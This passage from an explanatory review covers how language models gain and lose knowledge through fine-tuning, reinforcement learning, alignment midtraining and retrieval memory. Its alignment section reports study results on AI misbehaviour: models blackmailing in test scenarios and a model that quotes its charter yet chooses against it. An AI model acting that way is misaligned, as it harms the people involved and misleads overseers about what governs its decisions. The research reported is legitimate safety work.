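Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe post-training as bringing out knowledge from pretraining, but by this measure it added about 600 kilobytes of information about the test to the weights. The figure is rough because both lengths are upper limits. Both models' post-training data also included training problems for the test, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the effect.

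Program length is a poor guide to whether training has added new facts, because even a short program may contain many of them. Identifying a country takes about 7.6 bits, so 4,358 bits could specify which country each of some 570 invented places is in. But the length has to grow with the number of unrelated facts, because no prompt can draw out an arbitrary fact that the weights don't contain.

### Training the skill without the facts

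If a model learns manner and facts in different weights, a developer could train one without the other. Kaplan and colleagues tested this when they repeated the PaLM experiment, freezing parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B and training the rest on the same mixture of known and unknown facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of training.

| Weights trained | New facts | Old facts in the training set | Old facts in the test |
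|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, with the new facts left out | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers taught the model to answer in the right format but taught it almost none of the new facts. Training only the feed-forward layers had nearly the same effect as training all the layers, including the damage to existing knowledge. This fits the view that feed-forward layers store most facts and that new facts interfere with similar old ones.

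Real alignment data also contain facts, though usually in passing. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They used a language model to find the examples that contained facts and write questions about those facts, and they set some of the questions aside to test old knowledge. They also measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers in AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

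| Training on Alpaca | Answers preferred (%) | Accuracy on old facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

Accuracy on old facts peaked at 86.9 per cent during training, above its starting level, presumably because the model first learned how to answer such questions. Accuracy then fell 7.4 points from that peak under ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 1.7 under self-distillation and 0.9 when only attention was trained. Alignment data with few facts can therefore damage what a model knows. These results do not prove that the incidental facts caused the loss, because both protective methods also restrict other changes.

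A developer who only wants to change a model's style can freeze its feed-forward layers, though the resulting assistant will be somewhat less helpful. To add facts, the developer needs to update those layers, so self-distillation is a better choice than freezing them.

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, divided the attention weights further. The query and key weights determine which positions a token draws on, and the value and output weights determine what information it takes from them. The researchers trained each part of Qwen2.5-0.5B separately, either on a procedural task, predicting the output of short computer programs, or on answering 15,000 factual questions.

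| Part trained | Program outputs predicted (%) | Old facts kept while learning this (%) | New facts learned in a separate run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 29.4 | 67.2 | 1.0 |
| Value and output | 29.2 | 33.0 | 30.0 |
| Feed-forward | 21.1 | 6.8 | 92.2 |

Training all the weights on the procedure left the model with only 4.6 per cent of the old facts. Training only the query and key weights taught the procedure as well as training only the other half of attention, and did much less harm to the old facts.

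Peng and colleagues looked for the reason in a small transformer that had memorised random sequences. They reset one part to random weights, retrained the whole network on a tenth of the sequences and tested it on the rest. The network recovered up to 42 per cent of the remaining sequences after a reset of the query and key weights, up to 35 per cent after a reset of the value and output weights, and practically none after a reset of the feed-forward layers. The sequences must have survived in the feed-forward layers, and the retraining restored access to them. At heavier memory loads, the network recovered far fewer sequences.

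Loss of access is also easier to prevent. In a similar network, mixing 1 per cent of the old sequences into training on a new procedure raised the share of old material retained from 19 to 76 per cent when training changed the value and output weights, and from 28 to 56 per cent when it changed the feed-forward layers.

The two studies got different results on how completely facts can be separated from skills. When all the attention weights were trained and the feed-forward layers were frozen, models learned 46.5 per cent of the new facts in the experiment by Peng and colleagues and 1 per cent in the one by Kaplan and colleagues. The cause is unclear because the models, data and settings all differed, but freezing the feed-forward layers may not keep out every new fact. The depth of the trained layers may also matter. Zhao and colleagues reached 37.5 per cent on GSM8K when they adapted only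 the middle layers of OLMo 2 7B, against 28 per cent when they adapted all layers, though this comparison did not test factual knowledge.

### How a model reads out what it represents

Redirecting knowledge can also make a model's answers worse. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared how well six open base models and their post-trained versions judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Probes trained on the models' internal representations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse, lowering sensitivity (the distance between a model's average evidence for the two kinds of text, in standard deviations) by 0.34 on average.

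The result was the opposite when models judged whether negated statements were true. The probes detected the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until after post-training.

In a further experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news texts to the fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages, while the probes changed little. Correct labels thus led the model to learn a rule that failed on another kind of text.

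These results largely support the idea that post-training redirects existing information. However, they concern properties of a text in the prompt, and recalling a stored fact may work differently. When a model gives a wrong answer, a developer can use a probe to check whether the model represents the right one. If it does, a small amount of training may correct the answer, but the developer then has to test the correction on kinds of text not included in the training.

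### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

In reinforcement learning, a model must succeed occasionally before it has anything to learn from. Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They often measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

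pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 5 per cent of attempts has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), earlier work found that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both are given many attempts, which suggests that the base models could already produce the solutions.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 23.5 per cent of them in one attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's response can bring it close to its reinforcement-trained counterpart. Two tokens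 are too few to teach a model mathematics, so in those cases the base model must already have had the ability.

Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can do more. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, accuracy seemed to have levelled off at 30.0 per cent, but another 2,000 training steps raised it to 40.8 per cent, even when the scoring ignored format. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. But a feature can become active without adding an ability, so this evidence is indirect.

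*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new solutions by improving steps that the model can already perform. To see how this could work, suppose a problem takes n independent steps and the model gets each right with probability q, so it solves the problem with probability qⁿ. For 30 steps, raising q from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the chance of success from about one in 4.5 million to about one in 24. No practical number of attempts would have revealed the ability before training, even though the model could already perform each step, so whether to call the ability new is mostly a matter of definition.

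The limits of reinforcement learning are clearer for facts. It is a good way to make a model use a fact reliably but a poor way to introduce one, because a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information. A model that has no idea which of 200 countries a place is in needs about 200 guesses, on average, to earn its first reward, whereas a document names the country directly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews the dispute and calls it unresolved, but describes evidence that training on a stronger model's answers extends the range of problems a model can solve, because those answers add new knowledge.

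### Teaching values before fine-tuning

Alignment sometimes depends on specific knowledge, such as the rules a developer wants its model to follow. Several groups have tried to include this knowledge in the text used to train a model before it becomes an assistant. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. In some runs, about 1 per cent of the data was synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well or badly. The table gives the percentage of test scenarios in which the model chose the worse of two actions.

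| Text about AI | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most of it removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Much of the difference survived supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the positive documents chose the worse action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in midtraining, the last tenth of base-model training, gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model.

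The effect was weaker in a larger model with more demanding later training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described trials in which a model similar in size to o4-mini was trained on 340 million tokens of the same documents, then on reasoning but not on safety. A smaller difference remained on the multiple-choice scenarios. In conversations, models given documents about good AI and models given documents about bad AI behaved similarly, and usually at least as well as models given no documents. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

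Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had more success with documents that discussed the constitution, Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should think and behave, and with fictional stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent in scenarios where the model could resort to it. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour.

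Kutasov and colleagues also rewrote each set of documents as conversations in which an assistant stated the same content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations. The researchers suggest that a model learns most true information from documents in pretraining, whereas a conversation might teach it that the assistant tends to invent answers. They say they do not fully understand the effect, but on this evidence, documents seem better for teaching a model something new.

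In one experiment, training on conversations in which the assistant avoided misconduct reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant's answers also showed ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Alignment data can therefore teach more than a format, though this result doesn't show whether the model learned new principles or applied ones it already had.

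The strongest evidence of fragility comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented a trading world in which an AI decides which crew gets each trading run, either by the rules of a charter or by the lowest price. A model with about 110 billion weights read 190 million tokens about the charter, then trained on 8,192 example decisions for which both principles gave the same answer. When the principles later conflicted, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the lowest price, that figure fell to 13 per cent.

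The model could still state the charter and said it preferred rules to profit. Under reinforcement learning, a related model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning before choosing the cheaper crew. The knowledge remained but no longer determined the decisions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier evidence that pretrained behaviour is far more robust than fine-tuned behaviour, but midtraining on documents evidently does not guarantee that robustness.

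These experiments may disagree partly because the later training differed. After training on their documents, Kutasov and colleagues rewarded similar values, OpenAI rewarded solving problems, and Baines and colleagues trained on a few examples that contradicted the documents. Later training can also have broad effects by itself. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour well beyond the areas used in training.

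Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the example decisions. Training on the documents raised compliance with these rules from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in one with 27 billion weights. The gain shrank when they replaced documents showing the rules in use with general descriptions. A developer introducing a new rule should therefore include examples of it in use in the documents, demonstrate it again in fine-tuning, and test whether the model follows the rule as well as whether it can state it.

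## Adding a fast memory beside the weights

Most of the methods described so far write new information into the same weights that hold a model's older knowledge. In complementary learning systems theory, the brain first puts a new experience into a fast store and then gradually trains a slow learner on it. Language models already have something like the fast store. A developer can put a new fact in the prompt or use retrieval to add passages from stored documents. Neither changes the weights, so the new fact cannot overwrite an old one. These systems lack the slow transfer into the weights, which several groups have tried to add.

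### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts with placing the whole training set in its prompt. One test used the 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities from the reversal curse experiments. For some celebrities, the sentences always put the name before the description, and the model then had to pick the right name for a description from four candidates. Its accuracy was close to 100 per cent with the training set in the prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning.

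Guessing among four names would give 25 per cent, and the model scored about that before it saw the data. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero because it always preferred names it had learned in training to produce at the end of a sentence, and those were wrong here. Part of the gap therefore comes from this bias rather than from a missing association.

The prompt's advantage was smaller on other tests, including 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Accuracy with the prompt also fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, so a model may use a long prompt less well when its words are unfamiliar. The researchers also wrote 2,200 short articles about an invented hierarchy of 110 categories. Putting these articles in the prompt helped with reversals and two-step deductions, but hardly at all with categories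 about which the articles stated only one fact. Fine-tuning alone beat chance on these reversals, probably because other facts in the hierarchy suggested the same answer. A smaller model, Flash-8B, did worse on some tests with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them.

Lampinen and colleagues then used the prompt to improve the training data. They put the documents in a model's prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and inferences that linked one document to the rest, and added these to the fine-tuning set. The fine-tuned model now often matched or beat the prompted one. This is a simple transfer from the fast store to the slow one. It resembles EntiGraph's rewriting and shares its drawback, which is that the weights gain only the consequences that a person or model wrote down.

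### Information that becomes useful later

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) treats the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem. In early experiments on latent learning, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze. When the experimenters later put them back hungry, they hurried to the food, which showed that they had learned where it was before they had any use for it.

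Let x be a text, t a question about it that appears in training, and f(x, t) the answer. The text might be "Plato taught Aristotle" and the question "Who did Plato teach?" Suppose a language model has also learned from other texts how to answer a second kind of question, t′, such as "Who taught Aristotle?" It can produce f(x, t′) when x is in the prompt. The researchers predict that it generally cannot do so without x, because nothing in training pushed the weights to store that answer.

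They tested this with transformers trained from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigned a code symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some documents defined a codebook and others used it to encode a message. For some codebooks, they left certain pairs out of every encoded message but kept them in the definitions. The trained models could recite these pairs, and they could encode messages with them when the definition was in the prompt, but they almost always failed to do so from memory.

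A second dataset contained 20,000 relations in one direction and 19,800 of their reversals. The model failed on the 200 missing reversals. It had learned to reverse a statement in its prompt, but even after training on thousands of examples, it could not reverse one that it had stored.

The researchers then placed the relevant training document in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. The model did very well on both tests, whereas irrelevant documents alone gave no substantial benefit. The model also needed practice in using its prompt. When the researchers removed training documents that gave this practice, such as those stating a relation in both directions, accuracy reached only about 12 per cent on the reversals and 6 per cent on the codebooks. In a maze task modelled on the rat experiments, retrieval helped the agent find objects it had passed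 but never sought, though it was still much better at finding those it had trained on.

The original theory justified a fast store mainly by the need to avoid interference. These experiments add a second reason, that a stored text can answer questions nobody anticipated during training. They don't test the hardest part, finding the right document, because the experimenters chose it themselves.

### Confusion inside the fast store

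A real system has to search for the document, and similar documents make the right one harder to find. Psychologists call a version of this problem the fan effect. The more facts a person has learned about something, the slower and less accurate their memory for any one of them. *The Interference Gap* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared 112 people with three retrieval systems. The people studied sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park" and later judged whether they had seen a given sentence. The systems had to rank the right sentence first. One of them, dense passage retrieval (DPR), turns the query and every passage into vectors and returns the passage whose vector best matches the query's. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

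| Facts stored per person | People | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2 | 94.1 |
| 2 | 82.4 | 76.3 |
| 4 | 71.8 | 58.2 |
| 8 | not tested | 44.7 |

Guo and colleagues fitted both declines with

d′(f) = d′₀ − s ln f

Here f is the number of facts per person, and d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the match signals of the right item and its competitors. A larger s means more interference. The fitted s was 0.41 for people and 0.67 for DPR. It was 0.44 for HippoRAG, which links the people and things named in its documents into a graph inspired by the hippocampus, and 0.53 for ColBERTv2, which compares texts in finer detail than DPR. Only the difference between people and DPR exceeded the statistical uncertainty.

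These values are safer to use as a ranking than as measurements. Recognising a sentence is a different task from ranking it first, and guessing gives 50 per cent on the recognition task. The d′ values reported for people also fall about twice as fast as the fitted slope implies. Finally, the paper describes the systems' query as the person's name alone, which could not distinguish between eight sentences about that person. The best possible score would be 12.5 per cent, so DPR's 44.7 per cent suggests that the queries contained more than the name.

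The basic result is still plausible, because DPR compares vectors, and similar subjects have similar vectors. The same kind of overlap causes forgetting in the weights, but it does less lasting harm in a document store. Training a model on Bergadena can change its answers about Bergamo, while adding a page about Bergadena to the store can push the page about Bergamo down the search results without altering it. A more specific query or a better search program can still find that page.

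### Prompts that change quickly and weights that change slowly

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) divides learning between the prompt and the weights. Its method, Fast-Slow Training, teaches skills rather than facts. The main tasks were predicting the output of programs (CodeIO), solving mathematics problems, and writing search queries to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim (HoVer-hard). Most experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights.

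The prompts are the fast part. Every six training steps, a second language model reads some of the main model's attempts, including the errors, and proposes small changes to its instructions. The procedure scores the new prompts and keeps four or eight that work well on different problems. For the next six steps, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights, the slow part, while the model tries each problem with all the prompts in the set. Both parts try to maximise the same quantity:

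J(θ, Φ) = average of r(x, y), with y drawn from π_θ(· | x, φ)

θ stands for the weights, Φ for the set of prompts, φ for one prompt from it, x for a problem, y for the model's answer and r for the reward. The table compares the method with reinforcement learning alone. The ceiling is the accuracy, in per cent, at which a fitted learning curve levels off. The last column gives the number of attempts each method needed to match reinforcement learning's best result, including attempts used to test prompts.

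| Task | Ceiling, reinforcement learning alone | Ceiling, Fast-Slow Training | Saving in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 43.0 | 47.4 | 51% |
| Mathematics | 46.4 | 49.2 | 16% |
| HoVer-hard | 17.3 | 25.0 | 51% |

The time saving is smaller, since each step on CodeIO took about twice as long. The prompts probably improve faster because the text of a failed attempt can show where it went wrong, which a right-or-wrong score cannot. On an artificial path-finding task that the model almost never solved at first, Fast-Slow Training began to earn rewards after about 50 steps, compared with 250 for reinforcement learning alone.

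The weights also moved less. The researchers measured this with the KL divergence between the trained model's output probabilities and those of the original:

KL(π_train ‖ π_base) = Σ π_train(y) log [π_train(y) / π_base(y)]

At the same reward, the divergence was up to 70 per cent lower with Fast-Slow Training, although there was no difference in mathematics. The model also remained better able to learn a new task. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, accuracy fell to almost zero within 40 steps of further training on HoVer-hard. A model trained on mathematics with Fast-Slow Training learned HoVer-hard about as well as one without the earlier training.

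Whether the method reduces forgetting is less clear. In another experiment, Tiwari and colleagues trained one model on HoVer, CodeIO and physics questions in turn, for 200 steps each. At the end, every method they compared still scored between 44 and 46 per cent on HoVer, so none of them protected the first task better than the others. The difference lay in how well the model learned the second task:

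| Method | Final accuracy on CodeIO (%) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 20.4 |
| With replay of earlier tasks | 19.1 |
| With a penalty on KL divergence | 20.2 |
| With one round of prompt improvement per task | 34.2 |
| Fast-Slow Training | 40.6 |

Replay and the penalty guard against a loss that hardly occurred here, so it isn't surprising that they didn't help. The penalty's failure also suggests that limiting drift is not enough to keep a model able to learn.

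On CodeIO, Fast-Slow Training also left much of what the model had learned in the prompts instead of transferring it to the weights. The model scored 43.1 per cent with its evolved prompts and 25.1 per cent without them, while a model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 38.1 per cent with no such prompt. In mathematics, the weights held nearly all of the gain. The theory describes a fast store that trains the slow learner and can then let the memory fade, but a developer who discarded the CodeIO prompts would lose part of the skill.

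### Distilling the prompt into the weights

A more direct form of transfer is the kind of distillation used in the Zorvathine experiment, in which the teacher has extra information c in its prompt and the student sees only the question x. In the version that Tiwari and colleagues tried, the student writes an answer y and training minimises

L = average of Σ_t KL( π_student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, c, y_<t) )

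where y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. At every token, the student moves its probabilities towards those of the better-informed teacher. On HoVer, this carried some of the prompts' benefit into the weights, and the student eventually did better than the original model did with the prompts. It still levelled off well below Fast-Slow Training.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) applied the approach to knowledge from articles. When the teacher's prompt contained both the article and a worked answer to the question, the student reached 89 per cent accuracy under strict grading. The student did substantially worse when the teacher had only the article, and worse still when the teacher had only the answer. An article alone seems to give a weak and noisy training signal, presumably because the teacher still has to work out the answer.

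This may help explain why distillation did poorly in the Zorvathine experiment, where the teacher had the new fact but no prepared answer. However, the 89 per cent measures how well a student learned new material, while the Zorvathine scores measure what a model retained after training on many later facts. The method also requires questions with worked answers, which a developer with only new documents would first have to produce.

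Having the student write its own answers may also limit forgetting. According to Tiwari and colleagues' summary of *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), reinforcement learning on a model's own answers favours solutions with a low KL divergence from the original model, and a model tends to lose more earlier knowledge the further training shifts its output distribution.

This principle probably offers less for arbitrary facts than for skills. A mathematics problem has many acceptable solutions, and training can favour those closest to what the model would have written anyway. An invented place has one correct country. If a trained model gives the correct answer a with certainty, the KL divergence for that question is

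−log π_base(a)

whichever method did the training. For a country that the original model considered one of 200 equally likely answers, this is log 200 ≈ 5.3. No method can learn the fact fully with a smaller shift on that question.

The place-name experiments also suggest that the shift on new material is not enough to predict which old facts a model will lose. The city-like names and the random identifiers were assigned countries in the same way, so the shifts on the new questions were probably similar, but only the city-like names caused heavy losses. This evidence is indirect because nobody measured the KL divergence in those runs.

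### Choosing which layers to update

Wang, Gupta and colleagues took another approach to transfer and trained a model to choose where in its weights to put new information. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage and names up to ten of its 28 layers. The procedure then trains small adapters in those layers on statements that follow from the passage, merges them into the weights and moves on to the next passage. To teach the model to choose well, the researchers tried ten selections for each passage and scored each one by

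r = u − λf

where u measures how well the updated model answers questions about the new passage, f measures its losses on earlier passages, and λ sets the weight of those losses. They then trained the model to prefer the selections with higher scores.

The main test applied this process to 100 passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia text, one after another. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly without the passages in the prompt, both just after each update and at the end of the sequence.

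| Method | Just after the update | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Ordinary sequential fine-tuning | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| Learned selection, ignoring losses (λ = 0) | 34.3 | 14.6 |
| Learned selection, with losses counted (λ = 1) | 35.4 | 20.5 |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8 | 20.1 |

Learned selection kept far more than ordinary sequential fine-tuning. But after training on all 100 passages, the model answered fewer questions about them than it had before training, so the updates had erased more existing knowledge than they added. The last row suggests that most of the retention came from restricting updates to late layers, since a fixed choice did almost as well at the end. The learned choice mainly improved how much the model picked up at first.

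Wang and colleagues got better results when the model processed a single long document in pieces and then answered a question about it. With learned selection, it scored 42.3 per cent on documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, compared with 38.0 per cent when it had the whole document in its prompt. With only 40 documents, that difference is fewer than two questions. On 20 longer documents, the gap was 1.5 points, and training on the whole document at once scored higher than both.

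### Reserving a few memory slots

Choosing whole layers is a coarse way to limit interference, because every layer is used for many facts. Memory layers allow a finer choice. They contain a large table of slots and use only a few for any input, much like a feed-forward layer in which nearly all the patterns are inactive. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) updates only the slots most relevant to the new text and leaves most of the weights unchanged. It ranks the slots with TF-IDF, a formula from document search, which here favours slots the model uses heavily on the new text but seldom on other text. On factual questions, the method gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than full fine-tuning or LoRA.

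This applies the old remedy of sparse codes to a model that already has general knowledge. Early networks with sparse codes generalised worse, but a model with memory layers can keep general knowledge in its shared weights and store particular facts in the slots. The ranking carries a risk familiar from knowledge editing, because a slot that other text seldom uses may hold something rare instead of being nearly empty.

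Most existing models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them after pretraining. In its tests on the factual question sets TriviaQA and SimpleQA, updating selected slots let the model adapt quickly with very little forgetting. With full fine-tuning, the model learned less and became much worse at school mathematics. The paper also reports that choosing slots by a KL divergence score preserved more old knowledge when the new data gave only a weak signal, but the balance between learning and retention varied with the task.

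Outside language, *Episodic looking* (Rawlinson and Kowadlo, 2026) uses a fast memory to steer how a slower network interprets images. The combination forgot less than the slow network trained alone, but was slightly less accurate overall than existing continual-learning methods. The fast memory never trains the slow network, though the paper proposes using replay to do this next.

### How far the comparison with the hippocampus holds

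*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) reverses the analogy and uses a language model with retrieval to simulate human memory. Mistral 7B, an open language model, represents the neocortex. When the system receives a short story, a small additional network compresses the gist into a single vector, and the simulated hippocampus stores this vector with the phrases that are hardest to predict from the gist. To recall the story, the language model takes the vector and the phrases as input and generates the rest.

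The reconstruction fills in some details wrongly. For a story about a girl's trip to an aquarium, the stored detail was that she took a nap on the way, and the reconstructed version added that her favourite part was the shark tank. People make similar errors, inserting details that fit their expectations.

For the slow transfer, the researchers trained Mistral on its own reconstructions of 500 stories. In one story, Jane overslept and arrived late on her first day at work. Before this training, the model guessed from the question alone that traffic had delayed her. Afterwards it answered correctly without the stored vector, so replay had moved the fact into the weights. In a separate simulation with simple maps and family trees, a smaller network did better when it combined retrieved memories with its general knowledge of such structures than when it used either alone.

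The simulation thus reproduces the theory's division of labour, including transfer by replay. But when Spens and Burgess then trained the model on new stories, it forgot the old ones faster than people would. They gave it no reminders of the old stories, so some of the loss is expected from focused learning. The forgetting also points to a gap in the theory. If the hippocampal trace fades once the neocortex can reconstruct an event, the hippocampus can no longer replay that event to protect it from later learning. The researchers suggest that the neocortex might generate its own replay, but they did not test this.

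Another difficulty is that a stored vector's meaning depends on the network that decodes it. As replay changes the neocortex, an old vector may come to represent something slightly different, so training the slow learner could corrupt the fast store. The simulation omits this effect and forgetting in the hippocampus, and its search for stored memories is almost perfect. Prompts can have a milder version of the problem. When Tiwari and colleagues gave their trained HoVer model a prompt optimised for the original weights, accuracy fell from 21.2 to 17.9 per cent.

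Plain-text documents are less exposed to this risk because they remain readable after the weights change. A developer can also keep every document, whereas hippocampal memories decay, according to the theory. The archive can then supply passages for the prompt and old material for replay whenever the developer updates the weights.
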